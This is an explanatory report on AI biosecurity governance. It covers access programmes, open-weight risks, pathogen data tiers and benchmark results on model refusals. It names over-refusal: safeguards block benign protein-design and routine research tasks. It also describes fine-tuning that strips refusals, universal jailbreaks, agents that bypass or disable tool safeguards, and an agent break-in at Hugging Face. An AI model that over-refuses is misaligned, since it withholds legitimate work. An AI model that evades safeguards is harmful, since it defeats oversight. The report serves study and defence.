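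Press reports describe a beta version that opened later in September with two kinds of grant. A standard grant covers a team for a year, while a high-risk grant covers one project for six months and lifts the life-science blocks. Anthropic mentions neither in its announcement for scientists, so these terms are unconfirmed. If the reports are right, Anthropic reviews its riskiest access far more often than OpenAI's published terms require. A vaccine takes years to develop, so the Ghanaian laboratory would have to renew a six-month grant repeatedly.

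The laboratory can get Anthropic's ordinary products much more easily. Anthropic is offering 10,000 seats to scientists worldwide for a year. Standard seats are free, and premium seats, with five times the usage limit, cost $15 a month. The head of a laboratory at any academic or non-profit research institution can register, and any researcher can apply for up to $50,000 in credits per project. For now, though, Anthropic limits people working in biology and chemistry to its Opus models. A mathematician on the plan could use Fable for her research, but the vaccine laboratory would use Opus 5, which is available to anyone, for its virology questions.

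In *Claude Science (beta)*, Anthropic says that its research app, Claude Science, runs on the same models with the same safeguards. The company refers research organisations to its trusted access programmes if they want fuller access.

Security specialists have a clearer path to fuller access. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access, all of which include the company's most capable models. Security teams can apply through a web portal for the level that suits their work. Similar published levels for biology would let the Ghanaian laboratory see which one it could realistically reach.

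### Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

Google DeepMind is not known to have an application form, published criteria or standard terms for fuller access to its models' biological abilities. It has announced partnerships but has not explained how it chooses its partners. This may be partly because DeepMind has found no model at its critical level and so has fewer restrictions to lift. The Ghanaian laboratory has nothing to apply for, but it can already use the public AlphaFold database of protein structures.

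The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab will get its access by negotiation, as part of the contributions from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind that the government announced in October 2026. The access may matter more to the lab than the model credits, because credits are of little use if the model will not answer biosecurity questions.

Under OpenAI's standard terms for GPT-Rosalind, an approved organisation cannot share its access with outside users. If the Ghanaian laboratory worked with the British one, the AI Biosecurity Lab's own staff would therefore have to run the analyses and send back the results, unless the lab has negotiated different terms. That could help with a single well-defined question, but troubleshooting an experiment usually takes many exchanges with the people doing it.

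### Objections to the terms

Critics can fairly complain that a scientist's country is poor evidence of her intentions. Limiting access by country also keeps the tools from many of the places where outbreaks begin. Developers can reply that they need reliable records to check applicants against, and that domestic records are the easiest to find. Export controls also leave a company no choice. This is a reasonable defence of a short delay, and OpenAI needed only about seven weeks to open GPT-Rosalind to the rest of the world, but it does not justify restricting the Academic Plan to the United States. Foreign organisations can already apply for the same family of models through the ordinary route, so the restriction mostly determines who gets free seats.

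With Rosalind Biodefense and Anthropic's free seats, the Ghanaian laboratory might pay nothing for the models themselves. It would still need staff time and legal advice, and it would have to accept an indemnity with no upper limit. A developer could rightly answer that any laboratory working with dangerous microbes ought to have an accountable person and a reporting channel anyway, but the laboratory would gain more if its university met the security requirements once for all departments.

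Large firms have an advantage. They already have the compliance staff OpenAI wants applicants to have, and they can afford help from McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group and Bain, which OpenAI lists as advisers to organisations adopting the model. It is sensible to start with applicants who are easy to vet, and Rosalind Biodefense shows that OpenAI is also looking for small teams.

Anthropic has a more awkward conflict of interest. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab*, a Reuters story from September, reports that the company has its own laboratory for physical experiments, plans to run drug programmes, and bought the biotechnology startup Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. Novartis's chief executive sits on Anthropic's board. Anthropic therefore helps decide whether other drug developers may use a model that its own scientists already have. A spokesperson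 said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery, and the company plans to work on diseases that the industry neglects for financial reasons. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has turned down a competitor, but an outside body that heard appeals would make it easier to believe that it never will.

Neither company has published its full criteria for these decisions. OpenAI publishes principles such as "clear public benefit", but does not say how much benefit is enough or how strong an applicant's controls must be. The usual defence is that attackers would use detailed criteria to write convincing applications. That is a good reason to keep fraud-detection methods secret, but a weak one for refusing to tell an honest laboratory whether it failed on identity, security or the value of its project. This feedback would reveal little to an impostor, and would help the laboratory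 decide whether to hire a security officer or rewrite its proposal.

Stolen or misused credentials are the most serious concern, because an approved account is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one. An ID check during the application can't confirm who is using the account six months later. Administrative mistakes can also leave access open. OpenAI warns that a user with two roles in a workspace may still have access to GPT-Rosalind through one role after an administrator has turned it off in the other. A laboratory with no security staff could easily miss this when a student leaves.

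More frequent identity checks would help but would reduce privacy. Techzine notes that verification for Claude can involve storing a scan of a person's ID, a photo or video, and measurements of their face. The 24-hour reporting duty and the indemnity in the contracts also give customers strong reasons to be careful. But an indemnity only moves the cost of an incident to the customer, and a laboratory of eight people could not pay for a serious one. The main protections against a thief with a valid password are OpenAI's monitoring and the blocks on weapons-related requests that stay in place for approved users.

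## What can a developer promise about models it releases for download?

OpenAI and Anthropic can close an approved account if somebody steals the password, but a developer that publishes its model's weights cannot recall the copies people have downloaded, even if it later discovers that the model is more dangerous than it thought. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight AI, points out that users can also get around the built-in safeguards by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on their own data.

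The developer also can no longer see what people ask the model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* says Anthropic found the scientists it blocked in September 2026 partly because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. If the scientists had run a downloaded model on their own machines, its developer would probably never have known.

### Promises that survive publication

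Once people can run a model themselves, its developer can no longer keep promises to block dangerous answers, monitor use, suspend accounts or notify the police. The developer can still forbid weapons work in the licence, and might enforce that against a company that breaks it openly, but a licence will not deter somebody who is willing to make a biological weapon.

A developer can promise only what it will do before it publishes the weights. It can test the model in the most dangerous form users are likely to create, leave hazardous material out of the training data, or decide not to publish the weights.

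A 2026 study by Steph Guerra's team at RAND found that built-in refusals were cheap to remove. The team also found that the open-weight models it tested were close to frontier models in capability. Guerra would ideally like safeguards that survive tampering, but she is unsure whether anyone will develop them. She adds that closed models are not tamper-proof either.

Some open-weight models have weak safeguards even before anyone tampers with them. In SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of the questions about dangerous biological topics. SecureBio estimates that closed models are only about four months ahead of open-weight models in capability. If so, a restriction on a hosted model may keep an ability from the public for only a few months. Governments and DNA suppliers can use that delay to prepare,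 but it is short compared with the time it takes to pass a law or develop a vaccine.

### What open-weight developers say about biology

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its staff tried to make the model more dangerous, because the company assumed that some users would try to do the same. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how they trained the model on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. Even after this, gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its High level in biology.

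This finding remains relevant after release because removing safeguards doesn't invalidate it. But it depends on how hard OpenAI tried, and outsiders have since had more than a year to find better ways of training the model and can connect it to newer tools.

OpenAI would find it much harder to justify publishing the weights of a model it rates High, because users could remove most of the safeguards it has promised for such models.

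Few developers test open-weight models with tampering in mind. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four evaluation practices suited to open weights and reviewed 37 model families released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

Moonshot is among the open-weight developers with no known public position on biology, although it says its Kimi K3 model outperforms some frontier closed models in certain categories.

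### The case for openness

In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open weights. CBS News reports that they acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models make advanced AI more accessible, increase transparency and help people find and fix vulnerabilities. Guerra also considers open models a central part of the AI ecosystem because they support open research and let organisations run AI without relying on another company. For example, a hospital that runs an open model can keep patients' records on its own computers, and a virologist can ask questions that a hosted model's classifier would reroute.

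One incident supports the companies' argument about defence. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face's staff used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable had mistaken their work for an attempted attack. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, argues that systems which stop one attack can help stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, calls this overstated, because criminals can change tactics within a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt.

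His objection applies even more strongly to biology. A software company can repair a flaw and send the fix to every customer within days, but a new vaccine takes months at best, and then people have to receive it.

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, an essay on an online forum, makes a more unusual case for tolerating open weights, even for models that could significantly help amateurs make bioweapons. The author estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that publishing the weights of such models might cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. The author still thinks the benefits would outweigh the deaths, because open models reduce larger risks later on, especially the risk that people lose control of AI. But given the deaths and the uncertain benefits, the author would not actively campaign for release.

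The essay is useful because it estimates how many deaths could result from open models, but its argument depends on open models making a loss of control much less likely. Readers who doubt this benefit have no reason to accept so many deaths.

### AlphaFold 3 and staged access

Biological AI models learn from data such as DNA and protein sequences, and their developers often publish them openly. Of 57 leading tools that Chan and colleagues describe, 82.5% had at least one open-source component. Of the tools classified as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra worries less about pharmaceutical companies, which already keep many of their tools and data private, than about open tools and data, including those from universities and research institutes.

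Google DeepMind took a middle course with AlphaFold 3. While developing AlphaFold, it consulted more than 50 experts in fields from virology to national security. Its staff compared the model with resources scientists already had, such as the Protein Data Bank, a public collection that includes structures from viruses and other pathogens. An internal council then reviewed the assessment.

The company also distinguished AlphaFold 3 from tools that design new molecules. AlphaFold 3 predicts the shape of a molecule that a scientist gives it, which is useful for planning experiments.

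When the model launched in 2024, scientists could use most of its abilities for free on DeepMind's server. The company blocked a small number of viral protein sequences there to test how to screen requests without obstructing legitimate research. It later let academic and other non-commercial users download the weights.

The trial block could protect only the server, since DeepMind cannot screen what people do with a downloaded copy. DeepMind's main argument, that AlphaFold 3 added little risk compared with similar tools, does not depend on the server and may also hold for the download. But the company published its assessment for the server launch, and the assessment does not discuss what would change once people had the weights.

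### Evo 2 and data exclusion

Evo 2, a model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, works with whole genomes. It can predict the effects of genetic changes and help scientists design DNA. Because anyone can download the weights, its developers relied on a precaution they had taken before training, called data exclusion. It has four steps:

1. The developers decide which data could teach the model something dangerous. For Evo 2, they chose the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi.
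2. They remove those genomes from the training data.
3. They train the model on everything else, so that it has little opportunity to learn how these viruses work.
4. They test the model on the excluded viruses. A poor score suggests that the exclusion has worked.

Refusals leave the knowledge in the model, and a user who removes them can reach it. The developers use data exclusion to try to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge at all.

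*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence that leaving viral data out of training limits a model's abilities with viruses. Evo 2 did poorly at predicting how genetic changes affect viruses that infect humans. ESM3, a protein design model, also did noticeably worse on tests about viruses when its training data contained no viral proteins.

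The effect is less durable once people can modify the model. Some of the same researchers trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect humans. This made it better at predicting human viruses it had not seen and at predicting which variants of the COVID-19 virus would escape immunity. The results show that determined users can restore some of what the developers left out, though the tests measured only prediction, not whether anyone could use the modified model to make a working virus.

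Data exclusion also hinders medical research. Vaccine researchers want to know which variants will escape immunity so that they can target them. A large laboratory could retrain Evo 2 for this purpose, and a well-funded attacker could do the same, but a small laboratory may lack the computers or the expertise. The exclusion therefore most restricts people with few resources, whether or not they mean harm.

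Leaving data out of a model's training is less effective against people who can easily find that data, and many viral genomes are already in public databases.

### Proposals to tier pathogen data

Bloomfield and colleagues want to control the most sensitive data before AI developers can obtain them. They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels for data that scientists have yet to create. More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls at a conference marking the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar meeting, where biologists had agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering.

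| Level | What the data could teach a model |
|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not covered below, which includes the vast majority of biological data |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, persist in the environment or avoid detection |
| BDL-3 | How viruses likely to infect humans spread, cause disease, or resist immunity and treatment |
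| BDL-4 | What makes some variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than the known natural forms |

Scientists could use BDL-0 data without restrictions, and the controls would become stricter at each higher level. Most of the data that Evo 2's developers excluded would fall under BDL-1, the lowest level with restrictions.

Database operators could record who uses their data, limit how much each person can download, and look for unusual behaviour, such as a large download shortly before someone leaves their job. For especially sensitive data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments, where a scientist sends her code to a secure computer that holds the data and receives only results that have passed a check. If she trains a model there on highly hazardous data, she cannot remove the weights, so nobody could publish that model for download.

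Health researchers in England and the United States already study patients' records in this way. They have not used these environments for large AI training runs, which would need far more computing power.

Guerra made a similar proposal in August for large projects to generate the data needed to cure diseases, with tiered access to the datasets most relevant to misuse. The RAND strategy she led (2026) warns that several of its measures would lose their effectiveness if the United States acted alone. Data controls seem especially vulnerable to this, because data restricted in every American database could still be available from a single foreign one.

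Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in their tiers, which assume that a model can't learn the most dangerous skills from genetic sequences alone and also needs measurements of what a virus does. Several models already use sequences alone to predict how well viruses will replicate and spread. If larger models can do this reliably, restricting access to the measurements will achieve much less, and the researchers say they would have to revise the tiers.

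They would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because rapid sharing helps doctors and vaccine developers. This is sensible, although nobody could withdraw the data once the outbreak ended.

### NTI's framework for managed access

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in January, divides models into four risk levels. It distinguishes between giving someone the full model, with its code, data and weights, and letting them use it through an API.

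| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use the API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | Learns from a wide range of genomes or proteins, with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Designs versions of AAV, the gene-therapy virus, that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
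| 4: high | Learns from high-risk pathogen genomes, with new experiments to validate its predictions | Legitimate users with a specific project | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

From level 2 upwards, the checks for API users are one step lighter than those for people who receive the full model. The host of an API can watch for unusual patterns of use, screen requests and refuse to answer.

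To confirm that a user is identifiable and legitimate, the host verifies an email address or phone number, and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group. If the user must also have a reason for access, the host also confirms her identity by a call or an official ID, and looks for publications or other evidence that she belongs to the scientific community. For a specific project, the host also checks funding documents or the institution's oversight, or contacts a colleague who knows the plans.

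Developers should consider a higher level if a model uses new experimental data, produces designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many kinds of organism. Carter and Butchello accept that a full risk assessment needs biosecurity expertise that many developers lack. Two conscientious developers could therefore place the same model at different levels.

The experts they interviewed objected that checks of legitimacy tend to favour scientists at rich, established institutions. The Ghanaian vaccine laboratory should pass the email check easily, but might have more trouble convincing a reviewer who had never heard of its work. The experts also said that some scientists may hesitate to identify themselves because they fear their research interests will expose them to funding cuts or intimidation.

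Most scientific journals and many funders require university developers to share data and tools openly, which conflicts with restricting access to their models. Universities also seldom have staff to check users year after year. Carter and Butchello recommend shared platforms that would host models and check users, with funders covering some of the cost. That seems more realistic than expecting every laboratory to vet users itself.

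### The framework applied to AlphaFold 3 and Evo 2

Carter and Butchello do not assign a level to either model, but their examples allow a rough placement.

AlphaFold 3 resembles their level 1 example, which anyone could download. A cautious assessor might choose level 2 because the model covers so many kinds of molecule. At level 2, anyone could use the server, and identifiable scientists could download the weights. DeepMind's arrangement is similar, but it reserves the weights for non-commercial users. That condition probably protects DeepMind's business more than public safety, since working for a company is not evidence of bad intentions.

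Evo 2 fits the level 2 example because it is a general model trained on a very wide range of genomes. The framework would require people to show an affiliation before downloading it, and the licence would let them share it only with others who qualify, but anyone can currently download it. The developers' decision to exclude viruses is a reason to keep it at level 2, though its ability to help design new DNA favours a higher level.

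Experiments could strengthen the case for a higher level. RAND's podcast *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) discusses work in which AI models designed new viruses that infected bacteria. A successful experiment of this kind counts as validation under the framework, even though these viruses pose no direct threat to people.

If assessors moved Evo 2 to level 3, they could not apply the stricter checks to copies already downloaded. A developer can tighten access to a hosted model whenever new evidence appears, but has to judge an open model's risks correctly before publishing it. This is a good reason to offer a new biological model through an API first and release the weights only after other scientists have had time to test it.

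### Statements and commitments from biologists

Two contributors to an online forum, Shiying. H and ptnhean (2025), began to collect what developers of biological models say about misuse. Their first draft, described in *Biosecurity Statements Repository*, has around 10 to 20 examples and is meant as a reference for developers who know about the risks but are unsure how to discuss them.

The repository records eight kinds of action, such as consulting experts, filtering training data and publishing test results. AlphaFold 3's entry lists four: a statement acknowledging dual-use risk, expert involvement, an evaluation and community consultations. A reader can learn from these labels which steps DeepMind took, but not how well it carried them out.

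The small number of examples suggests that such statements are uncommon, but the compilers did not try to count every model. Chan and colleagues' figures for 57 tools measure how many are open, not how many have safeguards, so neither source shows what share of biological AI models have any safeguard or statement.

In March 2024, scientists who use AI to design proteins jointly pledged, among other things, to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. David Baker signed the pledge and later signed the letter to Congress on DNA synthesis, in which AI executives promised less than the scientists had. The scientists can still keep their promise after releasing a model, because it covers their own purchases rather than other people's use of their software.

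But the pledge is voluntary and leaves each laboratory to decide whether to publish a model's weights. Carter and Butchello observe that many developers in the life sciences have committed to addressing the risks, but have had few resources for working out which tools are risky or what to do about them.

### Agents that can operate biological tools

Biological AI models are difficult to use, which has been an unintended safeguard. A user has to choose the right tool, prepare the data, type commands or write code, and interpret technical results.

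The Frontier Model Forum warned in its July 2026 brief that general AI agents could do much of this for people who lack the expertise. An agent could increase the risk by giving more people the use of existing abilities, even if it made no scientific discovery. The Forum is also concerned that agents will help experts by combining several tools to produce designs that would otherwise be impractical.

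*Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could carry out initial interactions with such tools, and recommended further tests of whether agents can also design things with them. The finding supports the first part of the Forum's concern, but it does not show that a novice with an agent could complete a dangerous project.

Agents may also weaken the precautions developers take before release, such as data exclusion and managed access, by reducing the skill an attacker needs to get around them. The Forum expects that agents could help users rebuild a restricted tool from published papers and open software, or recover abilities that developers had filtered out.

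Safeguards on each biological tool are unlikely to be enough. The Forum cites experimental work suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable such safeguards. It recommends controls on the agent as well, such as extra authorisation, activity logs and human review for riskier work. The agent's developer should also monitor the code the agent runs and the tools it uses over many steps, since a single answer may look harmless.

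These controls work only if someone hosts part of the system. If a company hosts the agent, it can see when the agent uses a biological tool, even one that anyone can download. If a laboratory hosts the tool, it can check who is using it, and some of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed thought basic checks would help keep out automated users. But when a person runs both an open-weight agent and an open biological model on their own computers, neither developer can see or stop what happens. The next chance to intervene may not come until the person tries to order DNA.

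## Do the safeguards behave as the statements say?

When a developer hosts its own model, outsiders can check some of its promises by asking the model questions. These include OpenAI's promise of caution with dual-use biology and Anthropic's rule that its classifiers should let clearly benign requests through. Three groups of researchers published such tests between May and July 2026. All three finished testing before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic released Fable 5.2, so their scores apply to the safeguards on earlier models.

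### Who should get an answer?

SecureBio's test, BioTIER, covers the most models. It consists of 542 requests that 15 specialists with PhDs wrote by hand (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, *BioTIER*, 2026). Each request went into the set only after three rounds of review and a consensus among the reviewers. SecureBio sorted the requests into three groups by who should get an answer.

| Group | Requests | Members of the public | Verified researchers |
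|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance: a narrow set of subjects with the highest risk | 249 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern: legitimate research that somebody could misuse | 149 | Refuse | Answer |
| Related Biology: harmless questions, some of them close to risky subjects | 144 | Answer | Answer |

The groups correspond to levels of access. A public app should answer only the third group, and a trusted access account should answer the second as well. OpenAI's early special access programme made a similar distinction. SecureBio would allow answers on the first group only for specially vetted testers who need to check what information a model retains. It also wants developers to leave the first group's material out of training data.

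Of the 149 requests in the middle group, 92 concern pathogens and toxins on official control lists. SecureBio labelled these 92 so that a developer can keep them restricted even for verified researchers.

The testers sent each request to each model ten times, each time in a new conversation. Three other AI models then voted on whether the reply contained the substance of what was requested. Replies that gave only general background counted as refusals. This rule is fair to OpenAI because a model that answered a request for laboratory steps with a high-level explanation, as OpenAI promised, would pass.

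### The scores of 52 models

SecureBio tested 52 models from ten developers, starting in April 2026. The table shows one model from each developer, all recent except Meta's Llama 3.3. "Dangerous" combines the first two groups, which a public model should refuse.

| Developer and model | Dangerous requests refused, first run | Dangerous requests refused, July 2 | Harmless requests answered, first run |
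|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 86–89% |
| xAI: Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | 95–98% |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | 98–100% |
| Google DeepMind: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | 98–100% |
| Zhipu (Z.ai): GLM 5.2 | 33.4% | Not repeated | 98–100% |
| Alibaba: Qwen3.7 Max | Just over 30% | Not repeated | 98–100% |
| Moonshot: Kimi K2.6 | Below 30% | Not repeated | 98–100% |
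| Meta: Llama 3.3 70B | Below 30% | Not repeated | 98–100% |
| DeepSeek: V4 Pro | Below 30% | Not repeated | 98–100% |
| Mistral: Large 3 | 9–10% | Not repeated | 98–100% |

Refusal rates for the dangerous requests ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused 41.1%. The gap between the two Claude models fits Anthropic's safety framework, which reserves the strictest safeguards for the company's most capable models.

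Sonnet 4.6 also refused almost a quarter of the harmless requests, more than any other model. Most of the refused requests were about subjects close to the boundary, such as virology and biosafety, where a safety margin like Anthropic's would take effect. Marshall and colleagues found that Anthropic's models were more likely than others to refuse conceptual questions as well as practical ones.

Even the most cautious models were weak on one subject, which SecureBio does not name for safety reasons. It accounted for more than 40% of the dangerous requests that the four highest-scoring Claude models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every request on that subject. A model can therefore average 95% and still have a safeguard that hardly works in one area.

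A developer can also keep its own promise while the public gets the same information from another developer's model. The least cautious model alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous requests. SecureBio therefore argues that developers should agree on a minimum definition of dangerous content, though it accepts that a shared definition could lead them all to overlook the same dangers. AI companies partly funded SecureBio's work on BioTIER, but SecureBio reports that funders had no role in the design, the analysis or the manuscript.

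### Scores that changed within weeks

Three of the four models that SecureBio retested on July 2 had changed a great deal since their first test in May. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 28 percentage points. Almost all of its refusals in July came from a filter outside the model, compared with none in May, so Google had evidently added one. Gemini still answered nearly all the harmless requests, which is good evidence that a developer can block more dangerous requests without blocking more ordinary ones.

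GPT-5.5 moved the other way, losing 15 points. OpenAI had classified the model as High in biology, so the company's promise of caution clearly applied. In July it still gave substantive answers to almost half of the requests that SecureBio would refuse from members of the public.

This does not prove that OpenAI broke its promise. The company never said what share of requests its models would refuse, and SecureBio decided which ones were too dangerous. OpenAI may also have loosened the safeguards on purpose, to stop blocking legitimate work. But the promise to "err on the side of caution" is so vague that both the May score and the July score are compatible with it. A system card can't show whether OpenAI is keeping the promise either, because it describes the safeguards at release and the company can change them a few weeks later.

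### A perfect safety score for a useless model

A model trained to refuse every question about biology would get a perfect safety score on BioTIER, because it would refuse all 398 dangerous requests. It would also refuse all 144 harmless ones, so it couldn't help a student who wanted to know how vaccines work or a scientist with any other question about biology.

If SecureBio combined its two scores, this model would still get 73% for handling 398 of the 542 requests correctly, while GPT-5.5 would have got only about 65% in July. Marshall and colleagues avoid this absurd result by always reporting the two scores together.

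*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) deals with the same problem by measuring how well a model tells requests apart. It contains 47 sets of three requests about protein design. Within each set, the task stays the same but the protein changes. The benign version uses an ordinary human protein, the borderline version uses one from a dangerous pathogen, and the dual-use version uses one from a more tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. The researchers sent each of the 141 requests to each of 19 models five times.

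They then took the share of dual-use requests that a model refused and subtracted the share of benign requests that it refused. The result, a statistic called Youden's J, is 1 for a model that refuses every dual-use request and no benign ones, and 0 for a model that refuses both equally often.

| Model | All requests refused | Benign requests refused | Dual-use requests refused | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
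| Imaginary model that refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.13 |

Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate in the test, but it behaved almost like the imaginary model. Grok 4.20 refused half as often and was the best at telling the requests apart.

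Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, refusals of benign requests more than doubled, while refusals of dual-use requests were already at 100% and could not rise. Anthropic later described its classifiers from this period as narrow, but a filter that blocks three-quarters of design tasks on ordinary human proteins is not narrow for people who design proteins. Nearly all of Claude's refusals cited safety policy in much the same way, so Weidener and colleagues suspected that a filter was returning a few standard replies, rather than the model assessing each request.

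Youden's J treats every refusal of a dual-use request as correct, but the dual-use requests in RefusalBench all have a plausible research purpose, and a vaccine researcher might count a refusal as a failure. The researchers therefore added 15 requests with plainly harmful aims. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of these but only 17% of the dual-use requests, so it detected obvious danger well and was permissive about research.

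Counting refusals also misses partial answers. Gemini replied to 64% of the dual-use requests with an answer that left out substantive parts and added warnings. OpenAI promised the public something similar, so judging whether it has kept its promise requires reading the answers rather than relying on the refusal rate.

### Why the tests disagree

GPT-5.5 answered nearly all of BioTIER's harmless requests but refused 58% of the benign ones in RefusalBench, most likely because the requests differ. BioTIER's harmless questions are mostly short and conceptual, while RefusalBench's are requests for detailed design work. In another SecureBio evaluation, which supports this explanation, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions in two tests of knowledge about human pathology and molecular biology.

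SecureBio concluded from BioTIER that few general-access models refuse much legitimate science. That seems right for a student's questions, but the other results suggest that refusals are common for professional work.

The results for Kimi K2.6 are harder to reconcile. It refused fewer than 30% of the dangerous requests in BioTIER but about 95% of all requests in RefusalBench. Weidener and colleagues instructed every model to act as a helpful research assistant and reached many of the models through intermediary services. Either choice might have affected the results, but neither paper explains the gap. A model's score may not hold for other questions or other ways of accessing the model.

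### Alarming words and hidden hazards

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 107 longer tasks. Of these, 61 are routine analyses adapted from published research, often on subjects that sound dangerous. The other 46 are fictional requests that sound like ordinary research but conceal a hazard that only technical analysis reveals. The researchers tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent.

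Nearly all the combinations refused routine tasks more often than tasks with concealed hazards, whereas a good safeguard would stop the hazardous tasks and allow most of the routine ones. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Combinations that refused more routine tasks also tended to refuse more hazardous ones, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues think both kinds of refusal happen because the safeguards react more to the wording of a request than to the biology.

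Most refusals came from filters that the companies run outside the model. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, and the model itself declined only another 4%. When the researchers asked agents to judge whether a task was acceptable instead of doing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% before. This improvement is small. The sample is also small, because the filters blocked so many of the runs before the agents could examine the tasks.

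A developer's strictness cannot explain why its system would stop published research more often than a concealed hazard. Wintermute and colleagues say that each developer may set its own level of strictness, and they agree with an objection a developer could raise, that the routine tasks were not meant to be perfectly safe.

Outsiders also can't tell which safeguard failed. *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, a follow-up by LatchBio, which ran the tests, explains that the researchers could not separate the effect of the classifiers from that of other safeguards because the large developers keep their systems closed. A developer's statement may describe its classifiers accurately and still mislead readers about what users will experience.

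### Deliberate attempts to break the safeguards

BioTIER and RefusalBench consist of ordinary requests, but an attacker who met a refusal would probably try to get round it. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) employs experts to try this. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI said it had found universal jailbreaks, which override a model's safeguards across a range of harmful requests, in every system it had tested.

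AISI also found that some safeguards had become much harder to break. Its experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model as in another released six months earlier. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours. The trade association techUK notes in its summary, *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, that progress was significant on biological misuse in particular but uneven between systems.

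A safeguard that takes an expert several hours to bypass would probably stop a curious novice. It would not stop the well-funded team that Anthropic worries about, unless the developer noticed the attempts and closed the account first. A company's statement that its safeguards block dangerous requests is therefore best understood to mean that they block most people and delay the rest.

AISI reports that its biosecurity exercises with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. AISI works with developers to fix the vulnerabilities it finds, so a long list may partly reflect how much access a company gave. A company that never invited the testers would have a shorter list, but its safeguards might be worse.

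OpenAI also pays outside researchers to look for weaknesses. In 2025 it invited specialists to find a single jailbreak that would get GPT-5 to answer ten biological and chemical questions (*GPT‑5 bio bug bounty*, 2025). It offered $25,000 for the first success and $10,000 for the first team that needed more than one jailbreak (*GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*, 2025). In April 2026 it offered the same top reward for GPT-5.5, with five questions. In July it turned the scheme into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (*Bio Bug Bounty*, 2026).

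These contests test more than refusals, because a jailbreak counts only if it also avoids triggering OpenAI's moderation. But the public learns very little from them, because OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) requires participants to keep their prompts, the model's answers and all their findings confidential. OpenAI has good reasons not to publish a working jailbreak, but it could safely publish how many people tried, how many succeeded and how long it took to fix each problem. Without those figures, the higher reward is hard to interpret. OpenAI may have raised it because nobody had won, or because it wanted better researchers to apply.

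### A developer's figure and an outsider's

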